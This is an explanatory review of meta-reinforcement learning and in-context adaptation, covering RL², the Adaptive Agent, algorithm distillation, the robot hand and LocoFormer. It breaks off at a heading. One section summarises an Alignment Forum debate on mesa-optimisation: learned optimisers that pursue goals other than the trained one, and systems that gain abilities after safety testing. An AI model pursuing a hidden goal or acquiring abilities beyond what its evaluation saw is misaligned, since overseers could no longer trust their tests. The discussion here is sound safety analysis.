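The ten-pull bandit is a poor test of exploration, since the greedy strategy does almost as well as anything else. The bandit with 50 arms and 500 pulls is a better test, and RL² closed about 60% of the performance gap there between the greedy strategy and the best algorithm.

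In the random worlds, RL² beat the hand-designed algorithms in short trials and fell behind them in long ones. Duan and colleagues think it did better in short trials because it settled sooner on a good course of action. Ten episodes provide only 100 steps, too few to learn the hundreds of transition probabilities that define a world, and the hand-designed algorithms keep exploring as if the trial were longer. In longer trials, the outer loop has a harder problem. This fits their finding that the same network played the hardest bandit better when it was trained to copy a good player than when it learned from reward.

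They also trained an agent to find a target in a maze from camera images, with two episodes per maze. On 1,000 new mazes of the training size, successful episodes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. The success rate was above 99% on both attempts, so the gain came from shorter routes. But in about one maze in twelve, the second route was longer than the first, and the agent sometimes seemed to have forgotten where the target was. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

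### A learned procedure unlike the algorithm that trained it

The outer loop in Wang and colleagues' experiments was advantage actor-critic, an algorithm that makes actions more probable when they turn out better than expected. It explores by choosing actions partly at random. It is also model-free, meaning it doesn't build a model of how actions lead to outcomes. Several of the experiments tested whether the trained network's own way of learning shared these features.

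One experiment used a bandit with eleven arms and five pulls per trial. One arm, the target, gives a reward of 5, and nine others give 1. The target changes from trial to trial. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the target. For example, a reward of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. Pulling the eleventh arm is a poor choice for immediate reward, since it gives 0.55 on average and a random pick from the other ten gives 1.4.

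Over five pulls, though, pulling the informative arm once and then the target four times earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11.0 for trying the other ten arms one by one until the target turns up and then staying with it. The trained network pulled the informative arm first and then went straight to the target. Thompson sampling, even with the correct prior, searched among the ten possible targets, because the informative arm is never the best one to pull when the target is known.

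In another experiment, the payout probabilities drifted quickly in some trials and slowly in others. Old results lose their value sooner when payouts change quickly, so a good player should give recent results more weight. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to the network's choices and estimated its learning rate, the weight it gives to each new result. The estimated rate was higher in the fast-changing trials. The network's weights were frozen throughout, so this learning rate belonged to the inner loop and was separate from the one used in training. The network also achieved lower regret than the same learning rule with the best fixed rate.

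A task from neuroscience tested agents for signs that they used a model of their environment. The player chooses between two actions. The first leads to room X three times in four and otherwise to room Y, and the second does the reverse. One room gives a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%. Suppose the player takes the second action, lands in room X by chance and gets a reward. A learner that simply strengthens rewarded actions will repeat the second action, while one that accounts for where each action usually leads will switch to the first, which leads to room X more often.

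The network switched, although its training algorithm was model-free. Neuroscientists usually interpret this pattern as a sign of planning with a model, but Wang and colleagues point out that a model-free learner can also produce it if it represents the situation in the right way, and they suspect their network does this. The experiment therefore shows that the inner and outer loops behave differently, but it does not show how the inner loop works.

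Agents learned fastest in a task adapted from experiments with monkeys. The agent sees two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always brings a reward when chosen, and the pair stays the same for up to ten choices. The first choice has to be a guess, but from the second choice onwards, a well-trained agent always picked the rewarded picture, even with pictures it had never seen in training. With the better of two network designs and the best settings, 43% of training runs reached this maximum performance.

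### The Adaptive Agent

These early tasks were small, and it was unclear whether the method would work in a large and varied world. DeepMind tested this with the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained with the same trial structure as RL². (Like Wang and colleagues, they use "trial" and "episode" the other way round.)

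AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that it sees in first person as pixels. Each task has a goal, such as bringing two objects together, and a set of production rules. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close. The designers can hide some or all of a rule, so that the agent has to experiment to find out which objects combine and which combinations lead to a dead end. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then everything returns to its starting position.

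The scale was far larger than in the 2016 experiments. The main single-player agent had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, with one to six episodes per trial. Its memory was a transformer, a network that can directly access its records of earlier steps instead of compressing the past into one hidden state. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which introduced a grid version of this world that needs much less compute, reports that one AdA training run takes five weeks.

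Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. They scored the last episode of each trial relative to the performance of an agent fine-tuned on the test tasks. When AdA got more episodes, its last-episode score rose on over 80% of the tasks. With a single episode, its score matched an agent's that was trained only on single episodes, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

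"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" compares AdA with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the humans' over the first few episodes. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the result is stronger evidence that the two improved at a similar pace than that either performed better. In a typical hidden-rule task, AdA tried different combinations in the first episode or two, found the solution, and then carried it out more quickly in later episodes.

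AdA could also learn from demonstrations. When a fine-tuned agent controlled AdA's avatar for the first episode, AdA did better in the remaining episodes than it did without the demonstration, although it could not fully match the demonstrated performance. Its training had included no such demonstrations.

### What the adaptation depended on

Bauer and colleagues varied one part of the system at a time to find out which parts mattered. They used one training run per condition, reasoning that runs differed little.

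Task diversity helped. Agents trained on the 25-billion-task pool scored higher than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 200 million. The difference was largest on the harder test tasks, and the larger of the two model sizes gained more from the bigger pool. Even the smaller pool was huge, so the experiment doesn't show how few tasks would be enough. Task complexity also mattered separately, and increasing model size helped less when the training tasks were simpler.

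How tasks were chosen from the pool mattered at least as much. Agents trained on tasks picked uniformly at random did much worse than agents with an automatic curriculum, probably because most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach anything. A simple curriculum kept a task only if the agent's results on it differed suitably from those of a player that did nothing. A better one kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. It estimated regret from the last episode only, so it favoured tasks that the agent still did badly on after a chance to adapt. Its advantage over the simple curriculum grew with the number of episodes.

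Adaptation depended on the type and length of the agent's memory. A plain recurrent network, like the one used in RL², did not adapt in this world, but adding a mechanism for retrieving stored states recovered most of the transformer's performance. A longer memory also improved scores, especially after several episodes. The gains continued even when the memory was longer than the whole trial, perhaps because the transformer uses stored records more easily than information it has to pass through its layers.

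Agents trained on up to six episodes per trial kept improving until about the thirteenth episode and then stopped. Agents trained on up to 24 episodes kept improving for much longer, in runs that lasted over half an hour. Lengthening the memory without adding episodes did not help. One would expect this if the length of the training trial determines how much later exploration can still bring reward.

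Larger models adapted better, across transformers ranging from 6 million to 265 million weights. Size affected scores after several episodes more than scores on the first attempt. But when the largest model learned entirely from its own rewards, it did worse than a model less than a tenth of its size. It did better than the smaller model only when, for the first four billion steps, it also learned to match the action probabilities of a small, already trained teacher. Once again, the network could represent a better policy than reinforcement learning alone had found.

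Researchers have since looked for forms of memory that need less computation and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of task. Meta-World is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pushing objects and opening drawers. In two of its benchmarks, ML10 and ML45, agents train on 10 and 45 families of tasks respectively and are tested on others. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 50% on the held-out families, well above RL² and up to about 40 percentage points above other methods. Its agent's memory is a small network that takes a gradient step on its own weights with each new observation, while the rest of the agent stays fixed. The small network resets at the start of every episode, but summaries of earlier episodes remain available.

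The Meta-World result is weaker evidence of learning within a trial than it might seem. In ML10 and ML45, the agent can see the position of the goal, so the main thing hidden from it is the kind of task. When Najar and colleagues switched off the gradient steps in memory, the score on ML10 barely changed. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, the same change lowered success sharply, and even 25 episodes did not make up the loss. Much of the success on new families may therefore come from arm skills that transfer directly, with little need to learn during the trial.

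### Imitating a learner

An agent can also acquire the ability to adapt by copying. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, began by training a separate agent from scratch on each of many tasks with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They saved each agent's full history, from its clumsy first episodes to its skilled last ones. They then trained a single transformer to predict the next action in these histories. For task n, with observation o and action a at step t, and with h for everything that came before, the loss is

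$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\!\left(a^{(n)}_t \mid h^{(n)}_{t-1},\,o^{(n)}_t\right).$$

The transformer's input includes rewards, but it isn't trained to maximize them. To test it, Laskin and colleagues gave it a new task and an empty context, then let it carry out the actions it predicted. They added each action and its result to the context.

A bandit with two levers shows why this should produce adaptation. Suppose the source learner pulls each lever ten times in a fixed order, then spends the remaining 80 pulls on the one that paid more often. If each lever is the better one equally often across machines, a predictor that ignores the context can only guess those 80 pulls, at a loss of one bit each. Counting the coins from the first 20 pulls lets a predictor get the other 80 almost perfectly right, so training to predict the pulls amounts to training to compare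 the levers.

Training a model to copy experts does not have this effect. An expert who already knows the better lever pulls it from the start, so the model can predict every pull after the first by repeating the previous one. Looking at the coins would not improve its predictions. When playing by itself, a model that learned only to repeat the previous pull would pick a lever at random and stay with it, which on average is no better than choosing at random each time.

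One test of algorithm distillation was Dark Room, where the agent has to find an invisible goal in a 9-by-9 grid and knows only its own position. In a harder version, it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. This version has 6,561 possible tasks, fewer than 2,000 of which appeared in training. Algorithm distillation learned new tasks in context in both versions and matched an RL² agent trained for a billion steps. In a 3D water maze with pixel observations, it came within 13% of RL². A transformer trained only on expert records failed to explore or learn in most of these settings.

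Laskin and colleagues also started both models with part of a history from an agent of intermediate skill. The expert-trained model improved a little and then leveled off, while the model trained on learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal.

The context has to be long enough for the improvement to be visible, because over only a few steps a learning agent looks much like one with a fixed policy. Signs of improvement first appeared with contexts of about one episode, and contexts of two to four episodes gave nearly optimal learning.

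The transformer learned new tasks in fewer steps than the algorithms it had imitated. This is partly because those algorithms ran many copies of the agent in parallel and pooled their experience, while each saved history came from one copy. Each history therefore makes the agent appear to learn from less experience than it used. Laskin and colleagues got a similar effect with an agent that trained alone, by keeping only every tenth episode of its history.

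In both cases, the source agent had information that its record doesn't contain. Copying misled the model under the same condition in the example of the prize and the frog. The missing information did not prevent learning in these experiments, perhaps because a reward in Dark Room identifies the goal unambiguously.

The method's main drawback is the amount of data it needs. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that collecting enough learning histories may require training thousands of separate agents.

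### Naming the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used simpler training data than histories of learning. Each training example for their decision-pretrained transformer contains a sample of experience from one task, a situation in that task and the best action in that situation, supplied by a person or program that knows the task. The transformer learns to predict the best action from the experience and the situation. The experience can come from random play and need not show an agent improving.

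When the agent is tested on a new task, its context starts empty. At each step, the transformer assigns each action a probability of being the best one, and the agent samples an action from these probabilities and adds the result to the context. At first the probabilities are spread out, so the agent tries many actions. As evidence builds up, they concentrate on one action.

This is Thompson sampling, as Lee and colleagues prove for a network that fits the training distribution exactly. Their proof also requires that the actions in the sample of experience depend only on what the player had observed, not on private knowledge of the task. The same restriction on actions makes copying safe. For tasks with several steps, the proof also needs a slightly different training procedure from the one in their experiments.

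On bandits with five arms, the transformer matched Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound algorithm, a standard method that favours arms with uncertain payouts. It also did well when rewards were more or less noisy than in training. In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues tested it on 20 goals that were absent from training. Given a record of random play that had earned 1.1 on average, it earned 61.5. If the record included a step onto the goal, the agent went straight to it.

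When it had to collect its own experience in Dark Room, it learned faster than algorithm distillation and reached a higher final score than RL². The comparison with RL² is uneven because RL² was trained to adapt within four episodes and was scored after the fourth, while the others had up to 40.

The transformer can also outperform the algorithm that generated the experience it reads. In one experiment, the payouts of different arms followed a shared hidden pattern, and the experience came from a version of Thompson sampling that did not use the pattern. The transformer learned the pattern from the best-action labels. It clearly outperformed that version of Thompson sampling and came close to an algorithm that was given the pattern in advance.

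The decision-pretrained transformer also has the limits of Thompson sampling. On Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, the informative arm is never the best arm, so it would never appear as a training label. An ideal decision-pretrained transformer would search the other ten arms instead.

Another limit is that someone has to supply the labels. Lee and colleagues found that actions from agents trained separately on each task worked nearly as well as optimal ones, although this requires some of the same per-task training as algorithm distillation.

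Neither form of imitation has a loss term that rewards improvement, so both produce emergent adaptation by the definition used for GPT-3. But both methods were designed around data that no network could predict well without using its context to work out the task, so the adaptation was predictable from the data.

### Beyond the training tasks

All of these agents can handle new tasks from the distribution they trained on. A change in the distribution is harder, because the procedure they learned relies on regularities in the training tasks. Wang and colleagues showed this with two kinds of two-armed bandit. In one kind, the arms are linked so that their payout probabilities always sum to 1, and pulling either arm gives information about both. In the other, the arms are independent. Compared with agents trained on independent arms, agents trained on linked arms did better on linked arms and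 worse on independent ones.

The difficulty of the training bandits also affected transfer. Agents trained on linked arms with clearly different payouts did as well on linked arms with nearly equal payouts as agents trained on that harder case. Agents trained only on the harder case transferred poorly to the other linked bandits.

Laskin and colleagues tested a harsher change with ten-armed bandits. The rewarding arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in testing. RL² did well on the training distribution but failed on the reversed one. Algorithm distillation did nearly as well on the reversed distribution as the upper confidence bound algorithm that had generated its training histories. A likely reason is that this algorithm ignores the arms' numbers, so the transformer had no preference for odd numbers to copy. RL² earned more reward in training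 by learning that preference.

The decision-pretrained transformer would acquire such a preference from its labels. Lee and colleagues' guarantee for new tasks reflects this, because their upper bound on regret is proportional to the largest ratio of a task's probability in testing to its probability in training. For the odd and even arms, the ratio would be 0.95/0.05, or 19. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks that could never occur in training.

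More varied training is the usual remedy, but the variety has to cover everything that may change. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a grid world in which they could separately shuffle the layout of the cells and change the reward for each cell. They trained a version of RL² on different numbers of layouts and reward functions, then gave it six episodes on each test task. More of either helped, but the gap in performance between training and test tasks closed only when training included many of both.

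Reward functions are hard to supply because nobody can list in advance everything an agent may have to do. Grigsby and colleagues therefore combined meta-reinforcement learning with a method in which the agent practises many possible goals without being given rewards for them. The resulting agent kept most of its ability on the training distribution and could also adapt to reward functions from outside it.

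Entirely new kinds of task remain difficult. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several methods that learn from recorded data on ML10 and ML45. All of them struggled in the held-out environments, although training on more varied environments improved the results. Najar and colleagues' success rate of just over 50% is high for these benchmarks, but their agent still fails nearly half the time, even though it can see its goal.

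AdA's failures suggest that it often lacks a skill rather than information about the task. Human players solved a few of the hand-designed tasks that AdA could not. In one, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand. More episodes give an agent more information, but this helps only if the agent can already do what the information calls for. Bauer and colleagues also showed AdA human solutions to some of the tasks. These demonstrations sometimes worked remarkably well, but they could not make up for what its training tasks had left out.

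## Experiments where agents adapted without a separate reward for it

RL² and the Adaptive Agent adapted because their designers built the training around repeated attempts at the same task. In other projects, researchers trained an agent on a task such as walking or turning a cube in its hand, and found that it got better at the task during a single run. The reward had no separate term for improvement but could still reinforce it indirectly, and papers that call the result "emergent" do not always make this clear.

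### A robot hand in uncertain physics

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a neural network at OpenAI to control a five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the network only had to carry out the moves. Its goals were flips, which bring a different face to the top, and rotations, which turn the top face by 90 degrees.

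All the training took place in simulation, and no simulation matches a real hand and cube exactly. The group therefore varied the physics from run to run, including the cube's size and mass, friction, gravity and delays in the hand's response. A method called automatic domain randomization set the ranges. Training began in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. The method then repeatedly fixed one quantity at the edge of its current range and counted how many goals the network reached per run. It widened the range if the average was at least 20 and narrowed it if the average was 10 or less. The overall spread of the training worlds is

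$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right),$$

where d is the number of varied quantities and the two φ's are the upper and lower ends of the range for quantity i.

The network was recurrent, and its inputs were noisy positions of the fingertips and the cube, together with the current goal. It received neither the physical quantities nor its own rewards, so it could detect a slippery cube only from how the cube moved.

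Akkaya and colleagues predicted that this training would produce learning at test time, reasoning that a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for every world. But even a network of unlimited size would have to use what had happened so far to tell which world it was in. Limited size matters instead for whether the network learns one general procedure or stores many solutions and picks among them.

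### Wiping the memory and changing the physics

The group tested for learning by running 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand performed up to 50 flips in a row. The first flip took roughly 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds.

Such a curve can fall even if the network learns nothing. If the hand tends to drop the cube early in difficult worlds, the later averages come mostly from easy ones. Akkaya and colleagues therefore averaged the times only over trials that reached all 50 flips, so that every average covers the same set of worlds. This correction does not apply to the chance of failure, which also fell over the flips, so part of that fall may come from difficult worlds dropping out.

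They then interfered with the trials after the tenth and the thirtieth flip, in three ways:

| Intervention | Memory | Physics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory | Erased | Unchanged | Flips slow down, then speed up again; hardly any failures |
| Redraw the physics | Kept | New | Flips slow down, then speed up again; more failures than after a wipe |
| Disable a random joint | Kept | Unchanged, apart from the joint | Failures jump, then gradually decline |

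Wiping the memory doesn't change the physics, so the slowdown that follows must come from the lost memory. But that memory might have held something other than physics, such as the cube's current motion, which the network needs memory to track because its inputs include positions but not speeds. Redrawing the physics helps to rule this out. It leaves the memory intact, and a network that had learned nothing about the old physics should be about as fast, on average, under the new physics. The slowdown after both interventions is strong evidence that the memory held information about the physics and that the network used it.

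The 1.6-second improvement overstates how much this information helped. Flips after a wipe were much faster than the first flip of a trial, even though the network again had no information about its environment. Akkaya and colleagues explain that each trial starts with the cube in a random position, whereas after ten flips the hand already holds it well. Some of the improvement therefore came from a better starting position.

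When a joint was broken from the start, the network kept getting faster and more reliable over all 50 flips. When a joint broke partway through, its performance never quite reached the level of trials where the joint was broken from the start. The group suggests that the memory may have already encoded an intact hand and been hard to update, or that the network may have had less experience with the broken joint. Erasing the memory when the joint breaks would distinguish these explanations, because it should help only if the old contents were interfering.

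### Reading the physics from the memory

Akkaya and colleagues also tested directly whether the memory contained physical information. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict from the hand network's memory whether a quantity was above or below its average. At the start of a run, the probes did little better than the 50% expected by chance, but within seconds they classified the cube's size correctly more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50–60%. The group suggests that mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly and deliberately.

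A finer probe predicted which of eight equal ranges the cube's size fell into. Its uncertainty began near 3 bits, equivalent to a random guess among the eight, and levelled off at about 2 bits within five seconds. This resembles the narrowing posterior of an ideal predictor, although a probe can miss information stored in the network's memory.

They repeated the cube-size test on networks trained with different amounts of variety. These networks performed a simpler task, turning a plain block to a target orientation. The probe read their memory after 4.8 seconds:

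| Spread of the training worlds | Training time | Accuracy for block size |
|---|---|---|
| −0.881 | 0.64 days | 0.68 |
| −0.135 | 4.37 days | 0.75 |
| 0.126 | 13.76 days | 0.79 |
| 0.305 | Longer, at larger scale | 0.83 |

From the first row to the last, the typical range became about 3.3 times as wide. The rise in accuracy fits the idea that training on more variety helps a network learn to identify its world, but the first three rows are snapshots of a single training run, so the networks with more variety had also trained for longer. A cleaner test would compare networks trained for the same length of time on narrow and wide ranges.

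The real hand provides weaker evidence of learning. With two weeks of training, the automatic ranges led to an average of 3.8 goals per attempt, compared with 1.8 for ranges chosen by hand. The best network, which trained for months, averaged 26.8. In two of ten attempts it completed a full scramble of 43 flips and rotations, which is as hard as solving a scrambled cube. (Sensors inside the cube reported the positions of its faces. When the network had to rely on cameras alone, it never completed the full sequence.)

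This network also kept working when the experimenters put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though they did not measure how well. A single cautious grip that works in many conditions could produce the same results without any learning. The tests that can distinguish learning from such a grip, which wiped the network's memory or changed the physics, took place only in simulation.

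### What the reward paid for

The hand's network earned 5 points for each goal and lost 20 for dropping the cube, with small additional rewards for progress. A run could include up to 50 goals in one simulated world, and the network's memory carried over from each goal to the next. Training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.998 per 0.08-second step, so a goal reached 4 seconds after an action counted at about 90% of its value, and one reached 40 seconds after at about 37%. If each flip counts as an attempt, the cross-episode discount is about 0.9, well above the 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues use to make language agents explore.

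This is the objective of RL², except that nothing resets between goals. Akkaya and colleagues write that their approach is "directly based on" RL², and they also call the learning emergent. The two descriptions are compatible if "emergent" refers to the mechanism, since nobody programmed the network to store the cube's size. By the definition based on the training objective, however, the hand belongs with RL², because the reward for later goals reinforces what the network learned during earlier ones.

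Unlike a bandit player, the network controlling the hand never has to give up reward to learn, because handling the cube reveals the physics. Adapting would help even if only the current flip counted, because information from the first second is useful in the next few. The cube experiments are therefore good evidence that the network learns from experience, but they do not show that it would give up reward to gain information.

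### Trial and error in XLand

An agent that deliberately tried things out, even though its training never linked one attempt to the next, would be better evidence of experimenting. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reported trial-and-error experimentation in the first version of XLand, the simulated 3D world where DeepMind later trained the Adaptive Agent. Each task was a single two-minute episode. The agent knew its goal but did not see its reward, so it had to judge from the image whether it had succeeded.

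The main example is a puzzle with three cubes. The black and yellow cubes must both be near the purple one but not near each other, so the purple cube has to go in the middle. In the episode the paper describes, the agent first pushed the cubes together. At about 10 seconds it looked at the arrangement, in which black and yellow were too close, and then reshuffled the cubes several times. At about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement, looked again and stopped moving the cubes.

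This single episode is thin evidence of learning. Stooke and colleagues present their interpretation as a hypothesis and write that the agent "stumbles upon" the solution. An agent that moved cubes at random and stopped when the goal looked satisfied would behave in much the same way. To distinguish learning from retrying, researchers would have to show that each new arrangement depended on what had gone wrong with earlier ones. For example, they could count how often the agent repeated an arrangement that had already failed.

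The part about stopping has better support. Stooke and colleagues could tell from the network's internal activity whether the goal was currently satisfied, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. The agent therefore had a way to recognise success without seeing its reward.

In another test, Stooke and colleagues gave the agent a new goal after the equivalent of one minute on the first. For comparison, they also ran the test with the agent's memory wiped when the goal changed. The scores were almost identical. They interpret this as evidence that the agent copes well with new goals, but it also means that a minute's experience of the same world brought no measurable benefit. The goals were simple, and outdated information about the first goal may have cancelled out any gain from knowing the layout. Even so, the result differs from that of the robot hand, which was clearly slower after a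 memory wipe.

The agent also failed at a task that required experimenting with another player. It had to lead the other player to a particular floor without knowing what that player wanted. The only way to find out was to try different behaviours and watch the response, "which our agent does not do", according to the paper. The agent learned the task after another 30 minutes of training, which changed its weights.

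The reward partly encouraged even the shuffling of cubes. The agent earned a point for every step on which its goal was satisfied, so if it found a solution after 50 seconds, it could still collect points for the remaining 70. Earlier training had encouraged exploration more directly. The final agent was the fifth in a series, and each generation learned partly by imitating the best agent from the previous one. For the first two generations, the designers rewarded the agent for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. They did this because the ordinary reward discourages an agent from disturbing a world that may already satisfy its goal. The habit of rearranging objects may well have come from this stage.

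### New bodies and damaged legs

*LocoFormer*, a more recent robotics result, goes further than the hand because the robot improves after falling over and starting again. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one network at the company Skild AI to walk with about 100,000 randomly generated robot bodies. The bodies had two or four legs, some with wheels, and the network received no description of the one it was controlling. Its transformer memory could reach back many seconds, including to before a fall.

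They tested the network in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were absent from training. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Told the robot's body plan, but with a short memory | 0.78 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 |
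| Trained separately on each robot | 0.99 |

The third row suggests that a few seconds of experience can help more than a description of the robot's body. Practice made little difference on most robots because the first attempt was already nearly perfect. It helped most on a two-legged robot without ankles, where the score rose from 0.87 to 0.96.

Liu and colleagues tested real robots with changes that training had not included. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place at first, then walked by swinging its thighs widely. (This took seven to eight seconds according to the main text, but "tens of seconds" according to a figure caption.) Another robot, balancing on two legs without ankle motors, fell on its first attempt and walked steadily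 on its third. These are demonstrations, without counts of how often each one worked. The best quantitative evidence again comes from simulation, where the physics varied twice as widely as in training and robots stayed upright for longer the more time they had had to adapt.

Liu and colleagues trained for the improvement across falls that they call emergent. Their objective carries memory from one attempt to the next and sums the reward over all attempts with the same body, and they cite RL² as the source of the idea. Training did not include the particular damage, so "emergent" here means that a trained ability to adapt extended to changes outside the training set. This result is important for predicting what a robot will cope with, but it does not show whether adaptation appears when the objective does not reward it.

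A long record of the past does not guarantee adaptation either. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot-arm controller that receives examples of what it recently saw and did, so it can adjust to a new robot without further training. When the examples came from the immediate past, the controller learned to copy its latest actions. The developers fixed this by drawing examples from across the whole episode, which makes copying less useful.

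### The dispute over Botvinick's claim

In 2020, before most of these results, researchers on the Alignment Forum argued about what to conclude when a trained network is found to learn. They were responding to *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, Adam Scholl's post about the Botvinick interview, which also drew on a 2018 paper by Botvinick's group at DeepMind. According to Scholl, the group held that a second learning algorithm will arise whenever a system has memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and the training consists of a series of related tasks.

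Scholl took this as tentative evidence for mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network itself runs an optimisation process, possibly with a different goal from the one it was trained on.

Rohin Shah replied that the result follows from basic theory, because the best policy for an unknown bandit depends on past rewards and reinforcement learning often finds near-optimal policies. The first claim is correct and is the standard result about hidden tasks.

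The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Shah objected to treating the result as new, but he accepted that the network learned through its activity while its weights stayed fixed. He also thought it reasonable to describe the result either as "conditioning on observations" or as "giving rise to a separate learning algorithm".

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) later reproduced the group's bandit experiment. Training credited each pull with the rewards that followed it in the same game, so the objective rewarded adaptation. The trained network took longer to settle on a lever when the two levers gave similar rewards.

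Shah's second step is weaker, and he said it has many caveats. Fewer than half of the training runs in Wang and colleagues' picture-choosing task reached the best performance, and agents with a plain recurrent memory did poorly both in the Adaptive Agent's world and in Liu and colleagues' simulations. All of these systems met Botvinick's three conditions (memory, reinforcement learning and related tasks), so those conditions are not sufficient. A successful experiment therefore adds something to the theory by showing that training can find the adaptive policy with a particular network and set of tasks.

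The three conditions also leave out the requirement that tasks differ in some way the agent cannot see immediately. If a lamp lit up above the better lever on every machine, a network could meet all three conditions without needing its memory.

Evan Hubinger raised another objection, also found in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, that behaviour alone does not show whether a network contains an optimiser. Scholl answered that the network had passed a test designed to detect planning with a model. That does not settle the matter, because Wang and colleagues had already noted that a learner without a model can pass the test. Scholl also offered the intuition that an agent would need some kind of search to find its way out of mazes reliably.

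The later experiments with the robot hand don't establish whether the network searches through possible plans either. The probes and memory wipes go beyond ordinary behavioural evidence, since they show that the network's memory holds information about the physics and that the network performs worse when it loses that memory. But a network could read the cube's size from its memory and adjust its grip without any search. Hubinger's objection therefore stands, although it doesn't rule out that some of these networks do search.

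Botvinick's group also proposed that the brain's dopamine system slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which then learns quickly through its own activity. Jensen cites a 2023 experiment by Hattori and colleagues that fits this proposal. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, learning across sessions depended on changes in the connections between neurons, while learning within a session depended on ongoing activity.

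Another commenter, Vaniver, drew the distinction that matters most for safety. In "task location", a system already knows what to do in many situations and only has to work out which one it is in. In "task learning", it acquires a new ability. If developers consider a system safe because it lacks some ability, it could still gain that ability through task learning after testing has ended. The bandit results and the cube-size probes fit task location. The robot that walked on its thighs is the best candidate for task learning among these experiments, but Liu and colleagues had trained their network on bodies with widely varying proportions and joint limits, so it may have combined movements it already knew. Vaniver acknowledged that there is no sharp line between the two categories.

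## Experiments on which training data makes sequence models adapt

Experiments with robots and game-playing agents change many things at once, so it is hard to tell which part of the training produced the adaptation. Experiments with small sequence models can isolate the effect of the training data, because researchers construct every training sequence themselves. They train a network to predict part of each sequence, then test whether its answers come from the context or its weights.

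### Labels that a network can store or look up

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built their sequences from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each sequence contains eight drawings, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the network has to predict. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can store the label in its weights or, if the ninth drawing's character also appears among the first eight, copy the label from there.

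One test measures in-context learning with two characters that were absent from training. Their labels, 0 and 1, are assigned at random in each sequence, so the model can learn them only from the context, and guessing is right 50% of the time. Another test measures in-weights learning with a familiar character that isn't among the eight in the context, so the model has to recall its label from training. Guessing on this test is usually right once in 1,600 tries.

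Chan and colleagues mainly varied burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear in clusters. A rare surname, for example, may be missing from a thousand pages of text and then appear ten times on a single page. In their bursty sequences, the character to be labeled appears three times among the eight examples. A second character also appears three times, so the network can't succeed by picking the most frequent label. As the share of bursty sequences grew, the networks got better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning.

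Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 also strengthened in-context learning, as did a further increase to 12,800 using rotated and mirrored copies. With more characters, each one appears less often, so its label takes longer to memorise. In-context learning also grew stronger when a character could have several labels, or when its drawings varied more. All these changes make stored associations harder to learn or less reliable.

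Most of these networks had one ability or the other, whereas language models have both. Chan and colleagues got both in one network by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the character with rank r is proportional to 1/r^α. With 12,800 characters and α = 1, the ten most common account for about 29% of draws. At α = 1, the network stored the labels of common characters and could still learn new labels from the context. At higher values of α, in-context learning declined. Word frequencies in many languages have an exponent near 1, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

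Recurrent networks of the same size never performed above chance on the in-context test. However, the recurrent networks in RL² and the robot hand did adapt when training rewarded them for adapting over a whole trial. The failure therefore shows a limit of recurrent networks on this kind of data, not a general inability to learn from context.

### How many tasks are enough

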